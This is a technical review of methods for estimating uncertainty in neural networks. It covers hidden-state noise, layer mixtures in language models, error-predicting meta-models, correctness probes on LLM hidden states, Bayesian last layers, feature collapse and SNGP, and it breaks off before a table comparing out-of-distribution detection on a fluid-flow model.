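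*Evaluating uncertainty in probabilistic deep learning models using Information Theory* (Alvarez Chaves, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) presented the variational LSTM, which predicts river flow from rainfall and adds noise from a learned Gaussian to the hidden state. The established alternative in river forecasting leaves the hidden state unchanged and uses the output layer to describe a mixture of distributions whose shapes are chosen in advance.

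The full study, *A variational approach at uncertainty estimation in data-driven rainfall-runoff modeling*, found that adding noise to the hidden states produced forecast distributions that closely resembled those from the best existing mixture. It reports state-of-the-art log-likelihood, a measure of how much probability the forecasts gave to the actual outcomes. It recommends the variational LSTM mainly for finding the shape of the uncertainty, after which a model that needs less computation can replace it.

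### Why learned noise mostly reflects the data

This resemblance is what one would expect from the way these networks learn. Their training rewards them, directly or approximately, for giving high probability to the observed outcomes. If $p^*$ is the true distribution of outcomes for an input and $p$ is the network's forecast, the expected loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{p^*}[-\log p(y \mid x)] = H[p^*(y \mid x)] + \mathrm{KL}\big(p^*(y \mid x)\,\|\,p(y \mid x)\big).$$

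The KL term measures the mismatch between the two distributions and is zero only if they are equal. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the forecast therefore approaches the true distribution, and its spread approaches the noise in the data rather than zero. This spread is aleatoric uncertainty, even though the randomness is in the hidden state.

Training also does not determine how much of the noise belongs in the hidden state. If the outcome is the hidden state plus output noise, a hidden-state variance of 3 and an output-noise variance of 1 give the same forecast as the reverse. Hidden noise carries forward to later time steps while output noise does not, so a long series can help to tell them apart. But both kinds of noise still describe variation in the data.

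The Monte Carlo Transformer and the last-layer model also use the same noise variances for every input. Later computations can amplify or dampen the noise, but the training objective does not make the forecast wider for unfamiliar inputs.

### Can layers replace repeated runs?

*FLUE* (Gao, Gong and colleagues, 2025) obtains samples from one ordinary run of a language model. For each token, it takes the hidden states from a block of upper layers whose states point in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.75. It mixes these states using random weights from a Dirichlet distribution, which are positive and add up to 1, and draws a separate set of weights for each entry of the vector. It repeats the draw to get several mixtures and estimates the token's uncertainty from them. A small convolutional network then turns the sequence of token uncertainties into one score for the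 answer.

Their theoretical argument is that the entropy of a high layer's hidden state $h$ is approximately an upper bound on the entropy of the next token $y$. It assumes that the token depends on nothing else once the hidden state and the weights are known, and that the hidden state leaves almost no uncertainty about the token, so $H[y \mid h] \le \delta$ for a small $\delta$. The standard rules for discrete entropy then give

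$$H[y] \le H[y, h] = H[h] + H[y \mid h] \le H[h] + \delta.$$

The second assumption is a problem because a top-layer state determines the probabilities of the possible tokens, but not which token comes next. If the state assigns two words a probability of 50% each, $H[y \mid h]$ is one bit. In an ordinary run with fixed weights, the input also determines the hidden state, so $H[h]$ is zero. The bound then holds only if $\delta$ is at least as large as the uncertainty being bounded.

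Random mixing makes $h$ variable, but the bound can still fail because hidden states are continuous, and the entropy of a continuous quantity depends on its scale and can be negative. Suppose a hidden state is a single number spread evenly between 0 and 0.1, and the model chooses one word in the lower half of this range and another in the upper half. The word choice has an entropy of one bit and $H[y \mid h]$ is zero, but the entropy of the hidden state is about −3.3 bits. Multiplying the state by 100 and adjusting the output layer to match would raise the state's entropy to about 3.3 bits without changing any predictions.

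Gao and colleagues also argue that their samples approximate Monte Carlo dropout when the layers become identical and the Dirichlet parameter $\alpha$ goes to infinity. For $K$ layers, however, the variance of each mixing weight is

$$\mathrm{Var}(w_k) = \frac{K-1}{K^2(K\alpha+1)}.$$

With five layers, the standard deviation falls from 0.16 at $\alpha = 1$ to 0.02 at $\alpha = 100$. As $\alpha$ goes to infinity, all samples become the same, whereas samples from dropout at an ordinary rate still vary. The two methods might agree on the average prediction in that limit, but that would not make their spreads match, and an uncertainty estimate needs the spread.

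FLUE could still work in practice, but its results are mixed. Gao and colleagues tested it on five sets of questions covering trivia, web searches, text passages, arithmetic and biomedicine. They compared it with length-adjusted token entropy, with asking the model whether its answer is true, and with semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings vary. The table shows the AUROCs for detecting wrong answers, averaged over the five sets.

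| Method | All eight models | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUE | 0.792 | 0.836 | 0.635 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.802 | 0.804 | 0.805 |
| Length-adjusted entropy | 0.688 | 0.708 | 0.769 |
| Asking the model | 0.650 | 0.612 | 0.679 |

Overall, FLUE performed nearly as well as semantic entropy without generating extra answers. It did better on trivia, searches and text passages, and worse on arithmetic and biomedicine. It was the best of the four methods on Llama 3 but the worst on the closely related Llama 3.1, and the paper does not explain why.

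It is also unclear how much the random mixing contributes. FLUE's token scores correlated strongly with length-adjusted entropy computed from a single model, so the scores may mostly duplicate information already in the output probabilities. Feeding ordinary token entropies into the same convolutional network would have been a useful control.

### Decoding mixtures of layers

*Dual-Side Uncertainty Estimation*, which shares an author with FLUE, takes each token's hidden states from the last five layers and mixes them ten times, using one weight per layer for the whole vector. The model's final normalisation and output layer turn each mixture into a distribution over words. The token's uncertainty is the entropy of the average of these ten distributions. The paper drops the claim that the mixtures approximate a weight posterior.

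The paper calls the resulting score epistemic, but under the mutual-information formula this entropy is the total uncertainty, which can be high even when the layers agree completely.

Even disagreement between layers doesn't necessarily mean that the model lacks knowledge. Each layer revises the state it receives, so an earlier state may differ from the final one because the computation is unfinished. Suppose an earlier layer favours one of two words by 2 points and the last layer favours the other by 2. If we ignore the normalisation step, an equal mixture gives each word 50%, while the model's output gives the second word 88%. The mixture therefore shows high uncertainty even though the last layer clearly favours the second word. This may be a useful warning if late changes in the favoured word tend to accompany errors, but that would need to be tested.

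The experiments used Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that processes images and text, to infer people's intentions from social media posts (the MINA dataset) and pairs of products (MIND). An answer counted as wrong if its similarity to a reference answer fell below a threshold. A recurrent network, trained on labelled errors, combined the token uncertainties into a score for each answer.

| AUROC for wrong answers | MINA | MIND |
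|---|---|---|
| Layer mixtures with trained network | 0.631 | 0.548 |
| Average token entropy | 0.578 | 0.514 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.496 | 0.525 |
| Asking the model | 0.506 | 0.534 |

The method had the highest AUROC on both datasets, but on MIND it was barely better than guessing. Training on labelled errors may account for some of its lead. In a separate run, removing the part of training that ranks answers by severity lowered the AUROC on MINA from 0.676 to 0.638, but the paper does not test the trained network without the layer mixtures.

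The paper's headline AUROCs of 0.806 and 0.755 come from broader tests, in which half of the inputs combined an image or video with the wrong text and a separate detector looked for such mismatches. On MINA, that detector alone reached 0.790, while the score from the layer mixtures alone reached 0.588.

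## Can a second network learn to read errors from hidden states?

Distance and sampling methods use a fixed measure of uncertainty, either how far a hidden state is from the training data or how much outputs vary between runs. A second network can instead learn from past outputs which hidden states tend to accompany errors. It can pick up any pattern that predicts errors in its training data, including patterns that don't hold on other data.

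### Predicting the size of a forecast error

Navrátil, Arnold and Elder (2021), in *Uncertainty Prediction for Deep Sequential Regression Using Meta Models*, attached a second decoder to an LSTM encoder-decoder that makes forecasts. At each time step, this meta-model receives the encoder's final state, the base decoder's current state and its forecast $\hat y$. It outputs $\hat z$, an estimate of the absolute error. The two parts can share one loss:

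$$\mathcal{L} = \beta\,\lVert \hat y - y\rVert^2 + (1-\beta)\,\big\lVert \hat z - |\hat y - y|\big\rVert^2.$$

To get an interval, one multiplies $\hat z$ by a factor chosen on held-out data so that the band misses, say, 5% of outcomes.

The paper compares three settings for a meta-model, a second network that predicts the base model's errors. In the black-box setting, the meta-model has no access to the base model's internals. In the white-box setting, the base model trains first, and the meta-model then learns from its fixed hidden states. In the joint setting, both train together, and the meta-model finishes training on data that the base model has not been fitted to, because a model's errors on its own training data are usually smaller than its errors on new data.

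The tests used hourly traffic on a US interstate and simulated production from an oil field. In the drift tests, the traffic model no longer received the previous 12 hours of observations, and the oil data came from a different distribution. The table shows how much each method reduced a combined penalty for outcomes outside the band and unnecessary width, compared with a constant-width band around the same forecasts.

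| Method | Traffic | Traffic, drift | Oil field | Oil field, drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint meta-model | 59.3% | 55.6% | 46.6% | 50.5% |
| White-box meta-model | 55.3% | 42.3% | 44.9% | 43.8% |
| Black-box meta-model | 1.2% | −3.0% | 30.3% | 12.8% |
| Gaussian output | 25.5% | 17.5% | 45.5% | 4.4% |
| Ensemble of ten | 17.1% | 6.1% | 20.3% | −33.1% |
| Dropout, ten runs | 12.8% | 17.3% | 1.4% | −5.2% |

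Access to the base model's internals added 54 percentage points on ordinary traffic data and 15 on ordinary oil data. The traffic figure probably overstates the value of the hidden states, because the black-box model learned from the input features, mostly weather data, and apparently received neither the recent traffic volumes nor the base model's forecasts. Joint training helped most under drift. On ordinary traffic data, the jointly trained version's lead over the white-box version was not statistically significant.

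The ensemble and dropout bands again leave out noise in the data. The network with a Gaussian output learns this noise. It nearly matched the joint model on ordinary oil data, but its advantage almost disappeared under drift.

Another version of the meta-model predicted upward and downward errors separately. It got the direction right 83.3% of the time on traffic and 91.1% on oil. Navrátil and colleagues tried a simple correction, but it made the forecasts worse, even though errors with such a predictable direction should be correctable.

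### Paying for hints

Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Confidence for Transformer-based Neural Machine Translation*, trained a confidence score for translation without any labelled errors. A small network computes a confidence $c$ between 0 and 1 from the decoder's hidden state. During training, the system mixes the correct word into the model's prediction:

$$p' = c\,p + (1-c)\,y,$$

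where $p$ is the model's distribution over words and $y$ puts all probability on the reference word. A low confidence therefore buys a large hint, and the loss includes a charge for it. If the model gives the reference word a probability of $p_y$, the loss for that word is

$$\mathcal{L}(c) = -\log\big(1 - c(1-p_y)\big) - \lambda \log c.$$

Always buying the full hint ($c = 0$) would make the second term infinite. Never buying one ($c = 1$) avoids the charge but leaves the full loss on difficult words. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best compromise:

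$$c^* = \min\left(1,\; \frac{\lambda}{(1+\lambda)(1-p_y)}\right).$$

With $\lambda = 1$, the best confidence is 1 for any word with a probability of at least 0.5, about 0.63 for a probability of 0.2, and 0.5 for a probability of zero. The small network receives the hidden state but not the reference word, so it must learn which states tend to precede difficult words. The finished system translates without hints and uses $c$ as the confidence score. Since $c$ never falls below 0.5 in this example, even for a word with a probability near zero, it can rank words but is not the probability that a word is right.

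The method needed several adjustments to keep translation quality from falling. Hints were harmful early in training, so Lu and colleagues started with $\lambda = 30$, which makes hints worthwhile only for words with a probability below about 0.03. In the larger experiments, $\lambda$ then fell to about 1. They gave hints for only half of each batch, because the model otherwise relied on them instead of learning difficult words. They also computed the confidence from the lower half of the decoder's layers, because the top layer could not support both translation and confidence estimation well.

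On 250 Chinese–English translations, the confidence separated right from wrong words with an AUROC of 0.859, compared with 0.726 for word probability and 0.865 for Monte Carlo dropout. The gain over probability was smaller for whole sentences. On four language pairs, the confidence had a correlation with professional ratings 0.035 to 0.043 higher than length-adjusted sequence probability did. A large pretrained model fine-tuned on such ratings did better on all four pairs.

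### The same idea on language models

Retraining a large language model to add a confidence output is expensive. Current methods therefore resemble the white-box setting: they leave the model unchanged and train a probe on its hidden states. The usual probe is a logistic regression. For answer $i$ with hidden state $h_i$ and a label $r_i$ that is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, it computes

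$$q_i = \sigma(w^\top h_i + b)$$

and minimises the binary cross-entropy

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[r_i \log q_i + (1-r_i)\log(1-q_i)\big].$$

Here $\sigma$ maps the score to a value between 0 and 1. Each training step changes $w$ in proportion to $(r_i - q_i)h_i$. If the predicted probability $q_i$ is 0.3, a right answer moves $w$ in the direction of $h_i$ with a weight of 0.7, and a wrong answer moves it in the opposite direction with a weight of 0.3.

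What a probe can learn depends on which token's hidden state it reads. A state taken just after the question can only indicate whether the model is likely to answer correctly, while a state taken after the answer also reflects what the model wrote. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (Hager, Zeng and Andrews, 2026) tested both positions with three models on three sets of science questions. Ordinary probes had a higher AUROC at the later position in all nine combinations of model and question set. On the two difficult sets, their AUROC averaged 0.65 after the answer and 0.53 before it.

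Deeper layers usually work better. In *KA2L* (2026), the AUROC rose steadily with depth in Llama 3.1 8B but levelled off earlier in Phi-3.5-mini, so the best layer has to be found for each model.

A probe's training labels matter because an automatic scorer may mark a correct answer wrong if its wording is unexpected. In *From Signals to Transfer*, Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared several scorers with a human on 100 answers from each of three question sets. A language model used as a judge agreed with the human on 94% to 98% of the answers. ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference answer, agreed on 85% and 95% for two of the sets but only 55% for the third, a set of science questions. Probes trained on the judge's labels also had the highest AUROC, although the test labels apparently came from the same judge, which would favour these probes.

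### Which signals work best

Published probes tend to differ in their inputs, labels, prompts and test data all at once, so it is hard to tell why one beats another. In a June 2026 study, Srey and colleagues mainly set out to vary these factors separately. They trained linear probes on 19 kinds of input, using five language models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and seven sets of questions. Each set supplied about 1,000 examples, four fifths of them for training.

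The table shows AUROCs for some of these inputs on open questions, yes/no questions and multiple choice. The first column averages over all five models and the other two are for Qwen3-8B only, so the drop from the first column to the others is approximate.

| Probe input | Same dataset | Other dataset, same task | Other task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states, averaged over tokens and layers | 0.828 | 0.797 | 0.640 |
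| Attention to the input relative to the answer | 0.824 | 0.821 | 0.547 |
| Last token's final hidden state | 0.819 | 0.792 | 0.603 |
| Averaged states of every layer, side by side | 0.809 | 0.760 | 0.611 |
| Internal variance | 0.756 | 0.760 | 0.746 |
| Average probability of the top token | 0.572 | 0.585 | 0.571 |

When training and test questions came from the same dataset, plain hidden states and attention patterns were hard to beat. Keeping every layer's states separate gave the probe far more inputs but did not improve the result. Layer-by-layer Mahalanobis distances reached only 0.648.

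A linear probe was also enough for the strong inputs. Small neural networks improved predictions from weak inputs, such as single numbers, but helped little with hidden states and generally did worse on new datasets. In contrast, *KA2L* reports that a nonlinear probe clearly outperformed a linear "SE probe". An SE probe normally predicts semantic entropy instead of correctness, so the two probes may also have differed in what they were trained to predict.

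The probes needed few labels, and for Qwen3-8B most of the benefit came from the first 128 to 256 labelled answers. The prompt mattered more than the number of labels. On two multiple-choice sets, asking for one sentence of reasoning before the answer generally gave the weakest probes, and asking for long reasoning recovered part of the lost performance. Srey and colleagues therefore recommend direct answers as the default. Competition mathematics was an exception for one model, where reasoning improved both the answers and the probes.

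The probability baseline looks unusually weak in this comparison. Many prompts required the fixed word "Answer:", whose high probability dilutes the average. The probe also has to learn from each dataset whether a high value indicates a right or a wrong answer, and it can get this backwards. This probably explains why average token entropy, passed through a probe, scored 0.421 on other tasks, worse than guessing. Hidden states therefore probably have a smaller lead over probability than the table shows.

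### What survives a change of dataset

Changing the dataset lowered performance only slightly as long as the task stayed the same. When the task changed, the hidden-state probes lost much of their advantage, and the attention probe fell almost to chance. One plausible reason is that the last state after a yes/no question mainly encodes "yes" or "no". A probe may learn that one of these answers is more often wrong in its training set, which doesn't help with open questions.

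Internal variance lost almost nothing. It consists of three numbers: average token entropy, a measure of the overall spread of the layers' states, and their circular variance,

$$1 - \left\lVert \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{l=0}^{L} \frac{\bar h_l}{\lVert \bar h_l\rVert}\right\rVert,$$

where $\bar h_l$ is layer $l$'s state averaged over the answer. The circular variance is 0 if all layers' states point in the same direction and approaches 1 if their directions cancel out. These numbers contain no direct record of the question's topic or the answer's wording, so there is less that is specific to a dataset for the probe to learn.

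Srey and colleagues then tested a harder transfer by training probes on short answers from all seven sets and using them to find false claims in longer texts about people, cities, books and other subjects. The table gives the average AUROC over eight subject areas.

| Method | Qwen3-8B | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last hidden state, trained on short answers | 0.577 | 0.587 | 0.551 |
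| Last hidden state, trained on 256 claims from biographies | 0.620 | 0.594 | 0.562 |
| Internal variance, trained on short answers | 0.681 | 0.591 | 0.660 |
| Average token entropy, no training | 0.682 | 0.606 | 0.662 |
| Semantic entropy, five samples | 0.668 | 0.626 | 0.634 |

The internal-variance probe did not beat plain token entropy on any of the three models, although token entropy is one of its inputs and needs no labels. In the Qwen3-8B test, the probe trained on biographies had an AUROC of 0.782 on held-out claims from those biographies and 0.620 elsewhere. Part of this drop may come from the labels, since the judge had reference texts only for those biographies.

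When Srey and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B's texts through the smaller Qwen3-4B and used that model's hidden states, the internal-variance probe reached 0.687, slightly more than with Qwen3-8B's own states. With Gemma's states, it reached 0.643. Much of the signal therefore seems to reflect how plausible a text is to language models in general, rather than information specific to the model that wrote it. This allows a probe to check texts from commercial models whose hidden states are not accessible.

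### Creating errors to learn from

Training a probe requires examples of wrong answers, which are scarce when a model answers nearly every available question correctly. Hager and colleagues therefore damaged a copy of the model until it made mistakes on easy questions. They either applied dropout to its attention layers or trained it to do worse on those questions (unlearning). They then trained a probe on the copy's hidden states and applied it to the original model. The damage has to be mild so that the copy's hidden states still resemble the original's.

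Choosing the right amount of damage would normally require difficult questions with known answers, but the method assumes these are unavailable. Hager and colleagues instead chose the amount whose probe gave the most varied predictions on easy questions, within fixed limits.

The experiments covered three models, two difficult question sets and two token positions, for 12 comparisons. The main measure was the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Dropout improved it in 11 comparisons and unlearning in 10. For Llama 3.1 8B on graduate-level science questions, dropout lowered the score at the position after the answer from 0.494 to 0.227.

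However, most of the improvement came from lower confidence overall. In the Llama example, the AUROC fell from 0.685 to 0.624, and across the 12 comparisons dropout lowered the AUROC as often as it raised it. Always predicting a probability of 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25, and the dropout probes beat that in only four of the 12 cases. On easy questions, which these models answer correctly more than 90% of the time, dropout often made predictions worse. With Phi-4, it raised the Brier score after the answer from 0.020 to 0.054. Artificial errors thus seem to correct a probe's overconfidence on hard questions without making it much better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

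### Failures in long reasoning

A reasoning model may write thousands of words before it answers, and a warning is more useful if it indicates what went wrong. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, tested this on difficult mathematics problems, with two Qwen3 models of 4 and 8 billion parameters. They restarted each failed solution from many intermediate steps, usually 8 or 16 times per step, and counted how often the model still reached the right answer. If $V_t$ is that success rate after step $t$, the best rate still to come is

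$$V_t^* = \max_{t' \ge t} V_{t'}.$$

An attempt counts as lost at the first step where $V_t^*$ is 0.1 or less. Some attempts are lost before the first step and some at a later step. Others never count as lost, even though they end in a wrong answer.

A probe trained to predict whether final answers were correct had an AUROC of 0.81 for both models. The table shows how often it still gave a failed solution at least a 50% chance of being right.

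| Type of failure | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| Lost from the start | 71.7% | 79.7% |
| Lost at a later step | 71.4% | 81.5% |
| Still recoverable at the end | 49.0% | 46.6% |

The high rates are partly due to the 50% threshold, since most solutions were right and a probe will then rarely predict less than that. The difference between the types is more informative. A model that has made a decisive mistake may go on to reason consistently from it, while a solution that could still go either way may contain more signs of doubt. But a probe with a different design, trained partly on the success rates, ranked the last two types in the opposite order using the same hidden states, so the order depends on how the probe was trained.

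Finding the decisive step was harder still. For the 4B model, a probe trained to find it came within two steps in 46.3% of cases. Always picking the same relative position, late in the solution, did so in 46.9%, and the probe did not beat this rule in any of ten runs. Averaging several probes gave a small gain in one of two versions. The hidden states may still contain the information, because the step labels were noisy and, for about half of the solutions, the state stored for the last step came from an earlier one.

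### Does the probe only recognise difficult questions?

A probe can achieve a high AUROC by measuring only how difficult the question is, without assessing the answer. Suppose a model gets 90% of easy questions right and 10% of hard ones, and half of the questions are hard. A score that reflects only whether the question is easy or hard then has an AUROC of 0.90, but it cannot distinguish a correct answer from an incorrect one to the same question. Hidden states could support such a score, since *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) found that they encode a problem's difficulty, including information that next-token entropy does not capture.

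Knowing that a question is difficult still helps us decide when to distrust an answer. The objection matters more if simpler features would work as well, or if the probe is meant to pick the best of several answers.

Subhnil and colleagues tested the first possibility with a classifier that used only features of the written solution, such as how often it backtracks and where the answer appears. The classifier reached an AUROC of 0.78 for the 4B model and 0.77 for the 8B model, close to the probe's 0.81. Adding the probe's score raised these figures by about 0.04, so the hidden states provided some additional information. When the researchers statistically removed the effects of difficulty, length, problem source and answer format from the probe's score, its AUROC fell from 0.81 to about 0.73. These properties account for a substantial part of the probe's performance, but not all.

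They also checked whether the probe had memorised individual problems. Letting solutions to the same problem appear in both the training and test data raised the AUROC by less than 0.01, so the probe seems to have relied little on memorisation.

The strictest way to control for question difficulty is to compare a right and a wrong answer to the same question. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) made this comparison in a model that passes its hidden states through the same layers repeatedly, using states from before it stated its answer. Across different questions, the hidden states separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.683, nearly the same as the 0.681 from question features and output probabilities, and combining the two raised the AUROC by about 0.05. On 73 pairs in which both answers were to the same question, the hidden states reached 0.740,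 while the other features were close to chance.

This result suggests that the probe detects more than difficulty, though timing could also explain it. In a second set of 237 pairs, the right answer came later than the wrong one in 78% of cases, so the probe may have detected how close the model was to finishing rather than whether its reasoning was correct.

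## Do hidden states carry the same information as a distribution over weights?

A hidden-state score comes from one trained network, while a weight posterior describes all the networks that would fit the training data. The two give the same answer in one simple case.

### Where the two agree

Suppose that a network's earlier layers are fixed and only the weights $w$ of its output layer are uncertain. *Improved uncertainty quantification for neural networks with Bayesian last layer* (2023) defines a Bayesian last layer in this way. Let $h$ be the hidden state that enters the last layer, shifted so that its average over the training data is zero, and let the output be a number that depends on it linearly:

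$$y = w^\top h + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, s^2).$$

Before training, $w$ has a Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance $v$ in each direction. If the rows of a matrix $H$ are the $n$ training states, Bayes' rule gives a Gaussian posterior with covariance

$$\mathrm{Cov}(w \mid D) = s^2\Big(H^\top H + \frac{s^2}{v} I\Big)^{-1}.$$

For centred states, $H^\top H = nS$, where $S$ is their covariance matrix. A weak prior has a large $v$, so its term becomes negligible and the posterior covariance is about $s^2 S^{-1}/n$. The variance of the output for a new state is then

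$$\mathrm{Var}(y \mid h, D) \approx s^2 + \frac{s^2}{n}\,h^\top S^{-1} h = s^2\Big(1 + \frac{M}{n}\Big),$$

where $M$ is the squared Mahalanobis distance of $h$ from the training mean. The term $s^2$ is the noise in the data, which is aleatoric. The term $s^2M/n$ is the epistemic uncertainty about the last layer's weights.

In the earlier two-dimensional example, the points (3, 0) and (0, 1.5) had squared distances of 2.25 and 9. With $n = 100$ and $s^2 = 1$, their predictive variances are 1.0225 and 1.09. The epistemic part is four times as large for the second point, although the total variance is less than 7% higher. With 10,000 training examples, both epistemic parts would be 100 times smaller, but the distances would stay the same. The squared distance can therefore rank inputs by epistemic uncertainty, but we must multiply it by $s^2/n$ to get the amount.

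*Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling* (Grasselli, Chong and colleagues, 2025) shows that the same kind of formula covers linear regression, Gaussian processes and neural networks. The paper recommends fitting the formula's overall scale on held-out data, and notes that the result depends on the training inputs but hardly at all on the target values. This is why distance methods need no labels. It also helps explain why they miss many errors on familiar inputs, since $M$ stays small in a region with plenty of training data even if the model is systematically wrong there.

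### What a fixed hidden state leaves out

The derivation assumes the earlier layers are known, but they are also learned from limited training data. Consider a network that computes a single hidden number $h = ax_1 + bx_2$ and the output $y = wh$. If $x_2$ was zero in every training example, the data do not constrain $b$. Suppose training ended at $w = a = 1$ and $b = 0$. The inputs (1, 0) and (1, 5) then both give $h = 1$, so any score computed from $h$ is the same for both. But if $b$ varied between retrained networks with a variance of 0.04, their outputs for (1, 5) would have a variance of $25 \times 0.04 = 1$, while their outputs for (1, 0) would be unaffected by this variation.

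A version of the formula for the whole network can distinguish these inputs. It replaces $h$ with the gradient of the output with respect to every weight, which measures how much the output would change if each weight changed slightly. For the last layer's weights, this gradient is simply $h$. For $b$, it is $wx_2$, which is 0 for the first input and 5 for the second. This version is hard to use on large networks because the matrix to invert has one row and one column per weight. For a network with a billion weights, the matrix would have $10^{18}$ entries, which is why Grasselli and colleagues favour the last-layer version.

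Giving (1, 0) and (1, 5) the same hidden state is a simple case of feature collapse. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) gives another example. A network trained to separate two clusters of points in a plane mapped the whole plane onto a line, so that a point far from both clusters overlapped with the training data.

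Test accuracy does not show whether a network's features have collapsed. *Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty* (2022) compared two small networks that both classified about 99% of a test set correctly, although one of them had collapsed features.

Ulmer (2024), in *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing*, suggests that hidden states lose information because training encourages a network to compress its input and keep the features that help it predict the output. The network may therefore discard features that would mark an input as unfamiliar, and a density model fitted to the hidden states afterwards cannot recover them.

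Ulmer's experiments with text classifiers in Danish, English and Finnish fit this hypothesis. More training data sometimes made the uncertainty estimates worse on unfamiliar text, even as the classifiers became more accurate. Ulmer offers compression only as a possible cause. Compression may also matter less in translation, because a classifier needs only enough information to choose a label, while a translation model needs most of the sentence's content. Ren and colleagues obtained high AUROCs for several unfamiliar subjects, which shows that translation models can keep much of the relevant information.

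### Keeping different inputs apart

*A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (Liu, Padhy and colleagues, 2022) uses a spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP) to try to prevent collapse. SNGP constrains the hidden layers and replaces the output layer.

The constraint is meant to keep distances between hidden states roughly in line with distances between inputs:

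$$L_1\, d(x, x') \le \lVert h(x) - h(x')\rVert \le L_2\, d(x, x').$$

The lower bound rules out collapse, and the upper bound stops tiny changes in the input from causing large jumps. SNGP relies on residual connections, which add a layer's input to its result, giving $x + g(x)$. If $g$ shrinks every distance to at most a fraction $\alpha$ of its original size, it cannot cancel the difference between two inputs, and each layer multiplies distances by a factor between $1-\alpha$ and $1+\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, six layers keep the overall factor between 0.53 and 1.77. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the range is from 1/64 to 11.4, a much weaker guarantee.

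To enforce the limit, SNGP estimates the largest factor by which each weight matrix can stretch a vector, and repeats this at every training step. If the factor exceeds a chosen value $c$, SNGP scales the whole matrix down so that the factor equals $c$. For example, if the factor is 3 and the limit is 0.9, SNGP multiplies all the weights in the matrix by 0.3.

The new output layer approximates a Gaussian process, a model that expects similar outputs for nearby hidden states. It measures similarity by $\exp(-\lVert h-h'\rVert^2/2)$, which is 1 for identical states and 0.01 for states three units apart. An exact calculation would be too slow for large datasets, so SNGP converts each hidden state into random features

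$$\phi(h) = \sqrt{2\sigma^2/D}\,\cos(-Wh + b),$$

where $W$ and $b$ are random and stay fixed, $D$ is the number of features and $\sigma^2$ sets the overall scale. It then puts a Bayesian linear layer on these features. For squared error, the variance has the same form as in the derivation above, with $\phi(h)$ in place of $h$.

The Gaussian process can assign high variance to gaps in the training data. In the earlier example, where training states cluster at −2 and 2, a single Gaussian gives the empty midpoint the best possible score. An exact Gaussian process with many training states at those two points has 96% of its maximum variance at the midpoint.

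For classification, the match with Mahalanobis distance is looser. With two classes, a training example to which the model assigns probability $p$ is weighted in proportion to $p(1-p)$, so an example at 50% counts about 25 times as much as one at 99%. Mahalanobis distance weights them equally. Models that choose words with a softmax differ from the simple derivation for a similar reason.

SNGP runs the network once and lowers its confidence by dividing the output score by $\sqrt{1+\pi V/8}$, where $V$ is the variance. With two classes and a score of 4, a variance of 10 reduces the confidence from 98% to 86%.

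### Limits of the remedy

Van Amersfoort and colleagues tested the constraint with two other Gaussian-process classifiers trained on photographs of animals and vehicles. They measured how well each classifier's uncertainty could be used to detect photographs of house numbers. The AUROCs were 0.959 and 0.958 with the constraint, and 0.498 and 0.876 without it. Accuracy on ordinary test images was only about two percentage points lower without the constraint. But the unconstrained classifiers also used a different type of network, so the constraint may not account for the whole difference.

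Residual connections may do more to prevent collapse than the limit on the weights. *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) attributes most of the reduction in collapse to them, and finds that training a network to reconstruct its input does not prevent collapse. Transformers already have residual connections, so they may have some protection without SNGP.

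Keeping all distances is also undesirable. Liu and colleagues note that exact preservation is impossible when hidden states have fewer dimensions than the inputs, and that a very strict limit pushes each layer towards copying its input. They therefore tune $c$ on validation data. But a looser limit weakens the guarantee, and at $\alpha = 1$ the lower bound is zero. Encoding irrelevant features can also do harm. In *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods*, forcing a network trained on handwritten digits to encode colour lowered its performance on coloured digits.

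The constraint also requires a sensible distance between inputs, which *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) describes as difficult to choose for high-dimensional data. This is a particular problem for text because sentences such as "The bank approved the loan" and "The bank never approved the loan" share almost all their words but have opposite meanings. Preserving the distance between their word vectors would not guarantee that the hidden states reflect the difference in meaning.

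Van Amersfoort and colleagues found that, with a fixed number of random features, the variance from SNGP's output layer shrinks towards zero as the training set grows, even in regions without training data. In their one-dimensional example, SNGP's uncertainty in such a gap was high after training on 1,000 points, but after a million points it was as low as near the data. The simple formula has the same problem, since $M/n$ goes to zero for any fixed $M$ as $n$ grows. Their method, DUE, avoids this by comparing each new state with a small set of learned reference points instead of using random features.

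### A test on fluid flow

*Comparison of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ebert, Catalan Aragall et al., 2026) compares hidden-state and weight-based methods on a sequence model. The model replaces the computationally intensive molecular part of a fluid simulation. An autoencoder compresses the velocity field into a hidden state of 256 numbers, a recurrent network predicts the next hidden state, and a decoder turns that prediction into a velocity field.

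The network was trained on the swirls that form behind a cylinder. The unfamiliar inputs came from a distant region of the same flow, from Couette flow (the steady flow between two parallel plates, one of them moving) and from random noise.

The Gaussian process measured how close a hidden state was to the training states. The evidential method instead trains the network to output a distribution over the mean and variance of its own forecast. In the standard version of this method, the epistemic variance is the estimated noise variance divided by $\nu$, which acts as a count of supporting observations. The corresponding count in the last-layer formula is $n/M$, or about 44 and 11 for the two example points. That formula computes the count from the training data, whereas the evidential network has to learn $\nu$.

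The table gives AUROCs for detecting the unfamiliar inputs, first with the autoencoder alone and then with the full model. Ebert and colleagues tested only the three most promising methods on the full model.

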